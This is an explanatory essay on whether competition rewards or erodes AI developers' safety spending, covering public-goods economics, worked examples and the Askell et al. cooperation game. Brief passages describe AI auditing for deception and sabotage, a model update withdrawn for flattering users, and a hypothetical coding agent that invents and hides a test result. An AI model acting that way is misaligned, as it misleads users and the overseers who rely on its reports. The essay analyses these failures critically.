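# Do market incentives reward or erode AI developers' investment in safety?

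## What would it mean for the market to reward safety?

Safety investment is the money, computing power and staff time that an AI developer spends, and the delay it accepts, to lower the chance that its system causes harm. For example, a developer can test a model for longer before release, pay outsiders to attack it, give computing power to research on controlling it, or hold a product back until engineers have fixed a fault. People who study the industry disagree about whether competition between developers increases or decreases this investment.

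On one view, the market rewards safety because customers prefer products that work, scandals reduce sales, and courts can make companies pay for damage. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has also given companies strong reasons to build better tools for alignment, which means making an AI system do what its developers and users intend. His main evidence comes from automated auditing, in which an AI agent called Petri draws a target model into long, realistic exchanges and tries to elicit deception or sabotage. A second model then scores the result. Misalignment scores fell sharply over 2025, and Rinehart credits Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with progress, but not xAI. The fall is consistent with his explanation but doesn't prove it, since companies might have improved their models for reasons other than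 competition. He also leaves open whether the improvement can keep pace with more capable systems.

The opposing view is that companies spend too little on safety because much of the benefit goes to people who pay nothing for it, and companies that delay lose ground to rivals. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) made this case in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* while at OpenAI. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) present a mathematical version in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modeling firms that race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, as more firms enter the race in the model, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety. This result depends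 on the model's assumption that being first is enormously valuable.

Much of the disagreement is about who benefits from safety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* explains the economic terms for this. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, as with rice. It is excludable if someone can keep others from using it. Land is excludable, but a street light is not, because whoever pays for it cannot stop the neighbours from seeing by it. A private good is both rival and excludable, so its benefit goes to whoever pays for it and a market can supply it. A public good is neither rival nor excludable. Because people benefit whether or not they pay, each has a reason to let somebody else pay, and the market tends to supply too little.

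An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Pollution is the usual example of a harmful one. A factory and its customers agree on a price, and people downwind who had no part in the deal breathe the smoke.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons (2023)*, a proposal for a public trust to hold training data, classes the safety of AI systems as a public good. Nobody has to pay to benefit from a system that operates safely, and any number of people can benefit. The proposal also claims that developers will free-ride on one another's safety data, but notes that this depends on how safety affects what consumers do. If buyers seek out safer systems and pay more for them, a developer collects part of the benefit, which makes safety less like a street light.

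### Whom a failure harms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. To study incentives, it is more useful to sort them by who gets hurt. The report counts both unreliable answers and loss of human control over an AI system as malfunctions, but unreliable answers mostly hurt the customer, while loss of control could hurt everybody.

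*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot offers unqualified legal advice to someone asking about a cancelled booking. The error hurts the agency's reputation, so the agency will pay for a model that makes fewer such errors. The developer can sell it that model and withhold it from agencies that do not pay. This reliability is a club good rather than a private good, because one agency's use of the model takes nothing from another's, but that weakens the incentive little. According to *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021), private and group interests are typically easy to align when a good is excludable and non-rival.

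Even here the developer may not collect the full value of safety. In Tsoy's model, one company supplies an AI model to several competing firms, and only those firms suffer directly when it errs. These firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The supplier may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates return only part of the gain. Tsoy analyses only lower-impact errors, not catastrophes.

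Customers also have to be able to judge how risky each product is. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) argues that when buyers can observe the risk of each firm's product, they add the expected loss to the price and buy whatever is cheapest overall, so firms take the right amount of care even without liability. If buyers know only the average risk across the industry, a careful firm cannot charge more than a careless one, and without liability it takes no care at all.

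Third parties cannot put pressure on an AI developer by taking their business elsewhere, because they are not its customers. When a swindler uses an AI system to defraud a pensioner, the developer's customer is the swindler, who would prefer weaker safeguards. Customer pressure can therefore work against safety when the danger is misuse.

A catastrophe would harm AI developers along with everyone else. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-seeking firms that would both permanently lose their profits in a disaster. Self-preservation can restrain these firms. If the danger is high enough, unrestrained racing by both is not an equilibrium, because at least one firm would gain by changing course alone. If the danger is low, both race. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh observe that restraint would be easier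 to sustain if they also counted some of the loss to society.

A developer can lose no more than it has, but the world has far more to lose. Katja Grace makes this point about individuals in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022). Someone deciding whether to deploy the largest model yet built might think there is a 1 percent chance that it is the dangerous one. Cancelling the project would severely damage their career. Even if they care a good deal about humanity's future, they could still go ahead, because most of the harm of extinction would fall on others.

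A single piece of safety work can belong to all of these cases at once. Suppose a developer trains its AI agents to stop and ask before doing anything they cannot undo. A business that rents an agent will pay for this because it protects the business's database. The people whose records are in the database also benefit, without having bought anything. If the same training makes a very powerful system easier to halt, everyone benefits, and the developer can't charge them for it or exclude anyone. The work is a private good insofar as it prevents the customer's losses and a public good insofar as it helps prevent catastrophe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a similar example from the economist Mancur Olson, in which people need a ticket to watch a parade from the stands but can watch free from tall buildings along the route.

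Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) reach a similarly mixed verdict in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Companies bear the costs of safety measures and cannot capture all the benefits, but some of the resources that safety requires, such as computing power and specialist staff, are rival and excludable.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much it matters who bears the harm. The numbers are illustrative and describe no actual company.

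Let *s* be what a developer spends on safety, and suppose the expected harm from its system is 400/*s*, so that doubling the spending halves the harm. Society bears both the spending and the harm, so the socially best level of spending minimizes *s* + 400/*s*. Setting the derivative to zero gives 400/*s*² = 1, or *s* = 20. One more unit of spending prevents more than one unit of harm when *s* is below 20, and less than one when it is above.

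The set-up is a case of the standard model of accidents that Shavell presents. In that model, the social goal is to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm from accidents. An injurer who must pay for all the harm faces the same sum and so chooses the socially best amount of care.

Now suppose the developer bears only a share *t* of the harm, through lost sales, damages or other costs. It minimises *s* + 400*t*/*s*, so it spends the square root of 400*t*. That is 20 if it bears all the harm and 10 if it bears a quarter. In the second case, an eleventh unit of spending would prevent about 3.6 units of harm, but only 0.9 of those would have fallen on the developer, which is less than the unit it would spend.

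Halving the spending doubles the expected harm from 20 to 40 and raises the total cost to society from 40 to 50. But the developer is better off, because its own costs fall from 40 to 20 and other people bear the remaining 30.

Competition makes safety more expensive for a developer. Testing takes weeks, and when a competitor is close behind, the delay can lose the developer its first-mover advantage, the extra profit from releasing a kind of system before its rivals. Suppose lost time makes each unit of safety four times as costly to the developer. It now minimises 4*s* + 400*t*/*s*. If it bears a quarter of the harm, it chooses *s* = 5, and expected harm reaches 80.

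| Share of harm borne | Cost to the developer of one unit of safety | Safety spending | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| A quarter | 1 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| All | 4 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| A quarter | 4 | 5 | 80 | 85 |

The last column counts a unit of safety at 1 throughout, on the assumption that rivals gain all the sales a slow developer loses. But delay sometimes keeps a useful medicine or tool from people who need it. Part of the lost time is then a real loss to society, and the socially best level of spending is below 20. If all of it were a real loss, the best level would be 10.

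Making developers pay for all the harm they cause would not be enough by itself. In the third row, a developer that pays in full but is in a close race still spends half of what society would want on safety. Evidence that safety is profitable also doesn't show that companies invest enough in it. In the second row, where a developer bears a quarter of the harm and faces no race, the first ten units of safety pay for themselves. That developer can truthfully call safety good business, but society would still gain from ten more units.

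The example leaves out how a developer's safety depends on what its rivals do, which matters for catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the more capable of the two firms, so caution by the less capable firm doesn't reduce the danger while that firm stays behind.

### The share borne and the cost of delay

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe both problems in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped produce. They list four kinds of obstacle to managing AI risk: market failures, gaps in scientific understanding, information that developers have and outsiders lack, and the difficulty institutions have in keeping up and coordinating. They write that market dynamics may create a mismatch between what companies have reason to do about risk and what would be best for society.

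Companies have less reason to prevent harms when they bear only a small share of them, as with harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to a source. Many harms also fall on third parties. If someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that isn't included in the developer's costs. Lawsuits might make the developer pay for some of that harm, but Bengio and colleagues find it unclear whether existing liability law can do so. A claimant may struggle to connect an injury to a particular design choice, and model developers, application builders, deployers and users all share responsibility.

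A company that postpones a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. Governments that regard AI as strategically important can face the same choice between taking more time and falling behind. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is limited evidence that these measures work in the long term.

The passage says only "may", and it rests more on economic reasoning than on measurement. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report (2025)*, acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. It also noted that releasing risky models could damage users' trust and a company's reputation, which might give a developer that plans for the long term more reason to invest in safety than short-term competition suggests.

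Whether the market rewards safety depends on the share of harm that a developer bears and how much it loses by delaying. Customers, investors, courts and insurers are the main groups that could increase that share. The loss from delay depends on how close rivals are and how much the winner gains.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure the two forces against each other in a model of three competing laboratories. Each laboratory counts only its share of the danger that its speed adds, and each improves its odds of a commercial prize by arriving earlier. The paper compares this race with a common rule that limits the speed of development for every competing developer. In the main calibration, which Gan presents as a scenario and not an estimate, removing the contest for the prize first closes over 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between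 racing and the common rule. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap. The order matters because the forces compound. In the worked example, too, removing both forces reduces expected harm from 80 to 20, and whichever is removed first accounts for 40 of the 60-point reduction.

A new rival can also affect both forces at once. It gives dissatisfied customers somewhere to go, which raises the share of harm that a careless developer bears, and it makes delay more expensive. If the rival raised that share from a quarter to all of the harm, and the cost of each unit of safety from 1 to 4, spending would stay at 10. When customers never feel the harm, their freedom to leave gives the developer little reason to be careful, but the developer still faces the full increase in the cost of delay.

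## What did OpenAI's 2019 paper argue?

In their July 2019 paper, Askell and colleagues consider how the small share of harm that a developer bears and the cost of delay combine with what each company expects its rivals to do. If the ordinary incentives for safety are weak and being first brings an advantage, competing companies can all end up with riskier systems than any of them wanted. They are more likely to avoid this if each has good reason to think the others will be careful too.

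The paper's argument is mostly economic reasoning. It includes a payoff table and an inequality but no data on what companies spend. Fudenberg and Koh group it with analyses of AI competition that do not develop a formal model.

The paper is about responsible development, a somewhat broader idea than safety investment. A company develops a system responsibly if most people would find the risk of harm tolerable, given how bad the harm would be, and would accept the evidence behind the risk estimate. The harms include accidents, misuse and wider damage to society, such as lost jobs or military conflict. Meeting this standard takes staff, data and testing time, and can make a product worse or lose the company a sale. For example, a self-driving car with a speed limit is safer but slower, and a company that refuses to build a facial recognition system because it could undermine civil liberties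 gives up the revenue.

### Why most companies make their products safe

Askell gave a talk on the argument at Harvard Law School in April 2019. The Berkman Klein Center's announcement, *Having our cake and eating it too* (2019), opens with an objection: if competition makes AI developers cut corners, why don't companies in other private markets do so more often?

Askell and colleagues begin with the ordinary incentives to make products safe. As in Shavell's account, buyers who can judge a product's risk pay less for a dangerous one. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a car without working brakes, which people wouldn't pay much for. A company that sells a dangerous product also risks lawsuits, damage to its reputation and heavier regulation of its industry. If it expects to deal with the same customers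 and regulators for years, it should consider those risks when it decides how much to test.

Each of these steps can fail. Buyers or the company may not know how risky the product is, and a badly run company can make poor decisions about risk even with good information. Liability law and safety regulation exist partly to correct such failures by informing buyers, compensating people injured by products and making carelessness more expensive.

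Another problem is that a product can harm people who never bought it. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. Good brakes protect pedestrians as well as the driver, but the price of the car doesn't reflect what the pedestrians' safety is worth to them.

### Why those incentives may be weaker in AI

Askell and colleagues think that AI companies have the same incentives as other companies but that these appear to be weaker, for five reasons.

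Customers know little about the risks of the AI systems they buy. Their position is much like that of an airline passenger, who cannot check the software that flies the plane, since even specialists struggle to explain why a neural network produces a particular output. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor way to judge them when a failure might be catastrophic or impossible to undo.

Companies and regulators often don't know the risk either. An overconfident developer does too little testing without meaning to, and a regulator who can't measure the risk may write rules that are too strict or too lax. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, computer scientists still cannot give robust numerical assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours.

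Much of the harm falls on third parties. When a court buys software to estimate the risk of releasing people before trial, a biased estimate hurts the accused, not the court. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse to attribute to any one company. Others could be too large for the company or its insurer to pay for, or could fall on future generations, who can't boycott or sue anyone.

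Good rules are hard to write. Regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology, and a badly designed rule can discourage useful products or even increase the danger. AI companies can move abroad fairly easily, so countries may compete to offer the lightest rules. Some systems also act faster than people can respond, as when trading algorithms cause a sudden market crash. In 2019 hardly any regulation dealt specifically with AI, and this is the most dated part of the paper. The EU's AI Act came into force in 2024, and South Korea and California have introduced their own requirements, though according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* it was still too early to assess in detail how such laws affect risk.

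The last reason is that progress might come in a sudden leap. A company whose tools for cyberattack and defence were ten years ahead of everyone else's could undermine its competitors or seize resources, whatever its customers thought. Lawsuits would come too late, and courts might no longer be able to enforce a judgment against the company. Askell and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, and it is the most speculative of their reasons. But they add that steady progress could have the same effect if it were too fast for courts and regulators to keep up.

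In terms of the earlier worked example, ignorance, harm to third parties and weak rules all reduce the share of harm that a developer bears. A sudden leap would also reduce that share, and would make being first far more valuable.

### How rivalry lowers safety spending

A company that was certain to be first would still invest in safety, up to the level that customers, courts and regulators made worthwhile. Competition changes this if first place is worth more than second, and second more than third. A company spends each additional dollar where it expects the highest return, and a race raises the return on speed. It therefore moves money and staff away from safety work, except where that work speeds up development as much as other uses of them would.

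The cuts can then spread from one company to the next, an idea that Askell and colleagues take from a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. When one company cuts safety to move faster, its chance of winning rises and its rivals' chances fall, which gives them a reason to cut safety too. Suppose two companies each plan ten weeks of testing and expect to release on about the same day. One cuts its testing to eight weeks to come first, and the other responds by cutting to six. If they go on until each tests for a single week, they will again release on about the same day, but both products will be more dangerous.

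This race to the bottom is a collective action problem, in which all parties would gain if all cooperated but each expects to do better by not cooperating. In the extreme case, companies cut safety investment until winning is barely worth it, even with all the advantages of being first. A company might even release a system that it considers worse than no system, if it thinks that losing to a rival's system would be worse still.

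Some collective action problems between companies benefit everyone else. In a price war, the sellers would all prefer high prices, but they fail to keep them high, and customers gain. Antitrust law protects that kind of competition. When companies compete by cutting safety, however, both the companies and the public lose.

However, cooperation between companies can close only part of the gap. In the earlier worked example, developers that bear a quarter of the harm could gain by agreeing to stop racing, but they would have no commercial reason to raise spending further to the level that is best for society. Askell and colleagues rely here on the belief that many AI companies would prefer levels of risk closer to what is best for society.

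The objection from Askell's talk was that drug makers also profit from reaching the market early, but the pharmaceutical industry isn't known for a race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that companies in established industries already pay for more of the harm they cause, because of government regulation, the industry's own rules, lawsuits and customers. Together these raise the minimum level of safety to one that regulators and buyers generally accept.

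A footnote in the paper includes other possible explanations. A big technical lead may not be the best goal in such races, or an unidentified factor may keep drug makers careful and might do the same for AI developers. The paper doesn't test these possibilities against one another. If the main explanation is right, competition alone doesn't produce a race to the bottom, and the outcome depends on how much of the harm companies have to pay for.

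### When cooperating pays

To find out what would keep companies from racing, Askell and colleagues reduce the problem to two companies with two options each. A company cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and defects if it drops that level. Companies that cooperate in this sense go on competing in other ways. One company's payoffs are:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
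|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | *a* | *b* |
| Company defects | *c* | *d* |

Let *p* be the probability, in the company's own estimate, that its rival will cooperate. If the company cooperates, it gets *a* with probability *p* and *b* with probability 1 − *p*. If it defects, it gets *c* or *d* with the same probabilities. Cooperating pays when

*p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p*·*c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*.

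The rival makes the same calculation with its own payoffs and estimate. The two companies have a collective action problem if neither expects to do better by cooperating, even though each would prefer *a* to *d*.

The paper's five factors correspond to the five terms of the inequality.

| Factor | Term | Change that favours cooperating | What the change means |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* | Rises | The company thinks its rival is more likely to cooperate |
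| Shared upside | *a* | Rises | The company gains more when both are careful |
| Low exposure | *b* | Rises | The company loses less by being careful alone |
| Low advantage | *c* | Falls | The company gains less by being careless alone |
| Shared downside | *d* | Falls | The company does worse when both are careless |

A footnote in the paper swaps *b* and *c*, so the incentive to cooperate appears to grow as *c* rises and *b* falls. The inequality and the list of factors in the main text both give the opposite result.

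The inequality multiplies *a* and *c* by *p*, and *b* and *d* by 1 − *p*, so how much each payoff matters depends on how much a company trusts its rival. If the company is fairly sure that its rival will be careful, a change in *c* affects its decision much more than a change in *b*. If it expects its rival to cut corners, protection against being undercut matters more.

OpenAI draws its examples from older industries. It illustrates low exposure with an EU directive that required electronics makers to switch to lead-free solder. Manufacturers that kept using lead couldn't sell their products in the EU, so those that switched had little to fear from them. USB connectors illustrate low advantage, because a company that departs from the standard makes a plug that doesn't fit most devices. The example of shared downside is the nuclear power industry, which created its own inspection body after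 the Three Mile Island accident.

The ordinary incentives for safety change the same payoffs. Customers raise *a* and *b* when they pay more for safe products, and lower *c* and *d* when they pay less for unsafe ones. Liability also lowers *c* and *d*. Regulation does the same through fines, or removes the option to defect.

Askell and colleagues also use the factors to explain why some races are worse than others. When the leading companies are close together, each has more to gain by defecting, so *c* is higher. Each also knows that the other has more to gain, so *p* is lower. A company that underestimates the danger of its own system will overestimate *c*, and a cautious rival that notices this has less reason to trust it. Hostility between companies makes losing worse and so lowers *b*. OpenAI had tried to ease this kind of pressure in its 2018 charter. It promised to stop competing with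 and start assisting any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did.

### A worked example

The paper gives no numbers, so the values here are invented. Let *a* be 8, *b* be 0, *c* be 10 and *d* be 3. Both companies do better if both cooperate (8 each) than if both defect (3 each). But if its rival cooperates, a company gets 8 by cooperating and 10 by defecting. If its rival defects, it gets 0 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. So a company does better by defecting, however much it trusts its rival. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

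Suppose liability cuts *c* from 10 to 5, because a company that is careless while its rival is careful has to pay damages. Cooperating then has the higher expected payoff when 8*p* > 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), which holds when *p* exceeds 0.5. A company that puts the chance of its rival cooperating at 60 percent expects 4.8 from cooperating and 4.2 from defecting, so it cooperates. At 40 percent, it expects 3.2 from cooperating and 3.8 from defecting, so it defects. Game theorists call this kind of game a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

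If customers also reward a careful company when its rival is careless, *b* might rise from 0 to 2. A company then does better by cooperating whenever *p* exceeds 0.25.

| Situation | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Cooperating pays when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8 | 0 | 10 | 3 | Never |
| Liability cuts *c* | 8 | 0 | 5 | 3 | *p* > 0.5 |
| Liability cuts *c* and customers raise *b* | 8 | 2 | 5 | 3 | *p* > 0.25 |
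| Customers raise *b* to 2, without liability | 8 | 2 | 10 | 3 | Never |
| Customers raise *b* to 4, without liability | 8 | 4 | 10 | 3 | *p* < 0.33 |

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda, calls the two motives for defecting greed and fear. Greed is what a company gains by defecting when its rival cooperates (*c* − *a*), and fear is what it saves by defecting when its rival defects (*d* − *b*). Greed starts at 2 and fear at 3. Liability lowers greed to −3, so a company that trusts its rival to cooperate has no reason to defect. The reward from customers then lowers fear from 3 to 1, so the company needs less trust in its rival before it will cooperate. Without liability, the same reward would not lead the company to cooperate, because greed and fear would both stay above zero.

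The example assumes that damages reduce *c* and leave *d* unchanged. That could happen if courts compared a company's care with normal practice in its industry, so that a company no more careless than its rival paid nothing. According to the paper, though, liability would probably lower both payoffs. If a careless company lost 5 whatever its rival did, *c* would be 5 and *d* would be −2, and cooperating would be the better choice at any level of trust. Any penalty above 3 would be enough. A reliable penalty for carelessness can therefore encourage cooperation without trust between competitors, but only if it also applies when both are careless.

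In the last row of the table, more trust reduces a company's incentive to cooperate. Customers reward care enough that the company would rather be careful alone than careless along with its rival, but it earns most when it is careless and its rival is careful. It therefore cooperates only if it expects its rival to defect. Askell and colleagues note this effect of trust in "anti-coordination" games in footnotes. According to the inequality, more trust strengthens the incentive to cooperate when *a* + *d* is greater than *b* + *c*, and weakens it when *a* + *d* is smaller.

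In a Stag Hunt, by contrast, a company that shows more trust in its rival gives the rival a reason to trust it in return, and a visible loss of trust can spread the same way. With the threshold at 0.5, a small piece of bad news could move both companies from 8 each to 3 each. For this reason, Askell and colleagues see some value in forgiveness, since a company that retaliates at once may be reacting to a mistake or a misunderstanding.

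Companies also interact repeatedly, which usually makes cooperation more likely. Under the original payoffs, a company never does better by cooperating in a single round. If it defects against a cooperating rival, it gains 2 in that round. But if the rival then stops cooperating for good, the company gets 3 instead of 8 in every later round. A company that cares enough about the future won't give up 5 a round for a single gain of 2. Askell and colleagues therefore think their one-round table is more likely to understate the prospects for cooperation than to overstate them. Very fast progress would weaken this argument, because only one round might matter.

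Mutual caution can leave one company worse off even when it increases the two companies' combined earnings. Suppose a market leader would earn 5 and its follower 9 if both were careful, but the leader would earn 6 and the follower 2 if both were careless. The leader has no reason to agree to be careful. But if the follower paid it 2 to do so, each would end up with 7, which is more than either would earn if both were careless. The paper mentions agreements to share the economic gains from winning as one way to make such a deal.

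### Four strategies for cooperation

Askell and colleagues turn the five factors into four strategies that companies and others could begin at once.

The paper's first proposal is to correct mistaken beliefs. Some people think that developers can safely ignore the risks, or that rivals' interests conflict more than they really do. Others care too much about being ahead of a rival and too little about how well they do themselves. A company that makes these mistakes overestimates the gain from defecting and the danger of cooperating alone, so correcting them helps with low advantage and low exposure. Public statements of shared concern help with the other three factors, because companies learn from them what the others believe both sides stand to gain or lose. The paper's example is the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, whose many signatories committed to avoiding an arms race. Hostile talk about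 an AI race can have the opposite effect and cause the race.

Companies could also do research together, for example on mathematical proofs of what a system can and can't do, shared tests and datasets, or defences against fake images and video. If this work produces a cheaper way to make systems safe, companies will lose less by being careful and save less by cutting corners. Researchers also learn what other companies are working on, which builds trust, and useful joint projects make the shared benefits more concrete. But such projects have to stay within antitrust law, and results and code can be hard to separate from a company's secret product plans.

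The third strategy is openness. A company can publish how it makes decisions, explain why it released or held back a system, let outsiders visit its laboratory, or pay people who find faults in its products. Rivals then have more reason to believe that it isn't secretly cutting corners, and it has less to gain by trying. Askell and colleagues recommend opening up step by step, so that no company has much to gain by defecting at any one stage. They don't want full transparency, because some code and data are private and some systems are easy to misuse. OpenAI was itself trying partial openness in 2019 by releasing its language model GPT-2 in stages and sharing it early with a few research partners. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company in September 2026 to go further by giving outside evaluators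 offices, laptops and continuing access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said that his company would follow.

The fourth strategy is to add rewards and penalties. People can praise careful companies and criticise careless ones, customers and governments can pay more for systems that meet high standards, and lawmakers can ban some kinds of development. One suggestion specific to AI is to give companies early access to the newest computing hardware if they keep to agreed standards. Askell and colleagues expect well-designed incentives to help with all five factors.

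*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* calls its strategies robustly desirable, meaning that each should help substantially with at least one factor and is unlikely to do much harm to the rest. But it connects almost every strategy with almost every factor, so the factors give little guidance on where to start. A company or government with a limited budget would need to know how far each measure moves *b*, *c* or *p*, which the paper doesn't estimate. The worked example suggests why this matters. Rewarding the careful company was useless in one version of the game and halved the trust it needed in another, depending on whether liability had already removed the gain from defecting.

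### What the argument assumes

The argument so far assumes that companies benefit from being first. Askell and colleagues give the usual reasons why they might. An early company can patent its inventions or keep them secret, customers find it troublesome to switch, and chips, data and skilled researchers may run short before others arrive. But latecomers can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes in the market and wait until the rules are clearer. Some of the business research that the paper cites finds that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. When they do, companies gain less from speed and have less reason to cut safety. Askell and colleagues therefore describe their paper as an analysis of "more pessimistic scenarios" with at least a moderate first-mover advantage, and decline to make predictions.

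The argument applies even if no final invention ends the race and companies compete for years to stay ahead, as long as several are in contention and none has an entrenched lead. Once one company is far ahead, it has less reason to trade safety for speed.

The paper also assumes that companies care only about profit, which its authors find implausible. They use this assumption as a kind of worst case, reasoning that motives such as wanting to help people will rarely push a company towards carelessness. Their remarks on hostility suggest an exception, since a company that fears what a rival would do with a powerful system has a reason to hurry even if it cares nothing for money. They also warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling and so worsen the problem they want to solve.

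Finally, real companies choose how much to invest in safety, rather than between just two options. A company may invest too little because it failed to foresee the consequences, without deciding to defect. The table also assumes that each company can see what the other has done. If an agreement is vague, or if outsiders can't observe how much testing a company does, its rivals may not be able to tell whether it has broken the agreement, and so may not know when to stop cooperating.

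## Do customers pay for safer AI?

A business that rents an AI agent and a person who asks a chatbot to explain a contract both want the system to do what their instructions mean. To that extent, alignment is part of what customers buy, and a developer that improves it may be able to sell more or charge more. But customers pay for what they notice and like, and a system can please its user while harming them or someone else.

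### The case that alignment sells

An alignment tax is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make a system aligned. For example, if a model trained to refuse dangerous requests starts refusing harmless ones too, the lost usefulness is part of the tax. If all safety work imposed such a tax, competition would threaten it, because competing companies look for costs to cut.

But some safety work pays for itself. People who hope to make use of such work call it an alignment windfall, meaning an investment that a company expects to help align very powerful systems and also raise its profits within about a year. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers that score well. This made language models more helpful, less willing to assist with crimes, and much easier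 to sell as assistants. Another windfall could be a research tool that breaks a question into small steps and shows its work at each one. Users would pay for it because they can check the answer, and supervisors can see what the system is doing.

Whether safety work helps or hurts a company commercially depends partly on law and public opinion. For instance, if a government requires outside testing before release, anything that makes a model easier to test becomes more profitable. Companies also have to find the safety work that benefits them commercially. A young company that plans a month or two ahead may never look for the less obvious opportunities, and a company that finds one has a commercial reason to keep it secret.

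Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 essay *Want to win the AGI race?* goes much further, arguing that a company's ability to align its most advanced system could determine whether it can deploy that system at all. Current methods depend on people judging a model's behaviour. Once a model writes 100,000 lines of code that nobody can follow, people can't reliably detect bad behaviour, so they can't train the model out of it. The company then couldn't assure anyone that its model would obey the law, let alone that it was safe. Aschenbrenner concludes that even a company that cares only about winning should spend much more on alignment. A footnote adds that a 50 percent chance of alignment being the barrier to deployment would make solving it extremely valuable commercially.

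Customers play a fairly small part in Aschenbrenner's account. He expects most of the pressure to come from politicians, journalists, employees, company boards and security officials, who will become alarmed as AI grows more powerful. He compares this to Covid-19, when American society hardly seemed to be paying attention in February 2020 but the country locked down a few weeks later. He accepts that the response to AI will probably be clumsy, but thinks an overcautious public would make a convincing safety solution worth even more.

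So the argument holds only if someone can and will block systems whose safety is in doubt. If companies can deploy such systems anyway, the reward for solving alignment first mostly disappears. The reward also goes to whoever persuades people that a system is safe, whether or not it is. Aschenbrenner notes that if alignment techniques turn out to be valuable, companies might treat them as trade secrets. The company that discovered a technique would then have a strong incentive to develop it, but its rivals' systems would lack it.

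Rinehart thinks competition is already rewarding alignment. He quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, as saying that automated auditing gives developers, for the first time, an alignment score they can work to improve. Rinehart connects this to *Searching for Safety*, in which Aaron Wildavsky argued that people often learn what is safe only by trying things and correcting their mistakes, and that each correction adds to what they know and makes the next one easier. On this account, developers learn to make models safe by building and probing new ones, and stopping would mean giving up that knowledge.

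A falling misalignment score can mislead because it covers only the failures that testers look for and can recognise. When developers use a score as a target, they may fix what it measures and leave other faults alone. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 generally did well on the company's tests of behaviour, but after release it flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Rinehart reports a sharp fall in misalignment during the same year.

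Sales figures similarly fail to reflect problems that customers haven't noticed. Customers reward a model that appears to do what they want. If a coding agent invents a test result and hides it well, its developer loses no business until somebody finds out. The most worrying kinds of deception are therefore among those that customers are least able to punish.

Two points partly answer this. Petri, the auditing agent behind Rinehart's figures, does test for sycophancy, and its long exchanges are harder to prepare for than a fixed list of questions. Customers also don't need to test everything themselves. Few people could inspect a kettle's wiring, but they can look for a safety mark, and a trusted testing body could provide a similar mark for AI. The market would then reward whatever that body measured, so the body would need to measure the right things.

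### How much would business customers spend?

Tsoy's model, in which one provider supplies several competing clients, gives a formula for how much those clients would spend on safety.

The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model. Each client then bargains with the provider over the fee, before choosing how much extra safety training to do with its own data. Finally, the clients decide how much to produce and compete for consumers. Everyone can foresee the later moves, so Tsoy solves the game backwards, starting with the competition for consumers.

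Take the client's choice of safety training. Let *K* be the total amount of safety training in the client's version of the model, including the useful part of what the provider did. The client wants to minimise

*Ab*/*K*^*β* + *λK*.

The first term is the profit it loses through accidents, and the second is the cost of training. Here *b* is the size of the accident costs that training can reduce, *β* is how quickly those costs fall as training increases, *A* is how strongly the firm's profit responds to its costs, and *λ* is the price of a unit of training. The client should stop when another unit would save exactly what it costs, which happens when *βbA*/*K*^(*β*+1) = *λ*. Rearranging gives Tsoy's formula for the level that clients aim for:

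*k*_m = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1+*β*)).

If *β* is 1 and *bA*/*λ* is 100, the level of training is the square root of 100, or 10. If accidents then become twice as expensive, perhaps because consumers become less forgiving, *b* doubles and the level rises to the square root of 200, or about 14. Spending rises by only about 41 percent because each additional unit of training prevents less than the one before.

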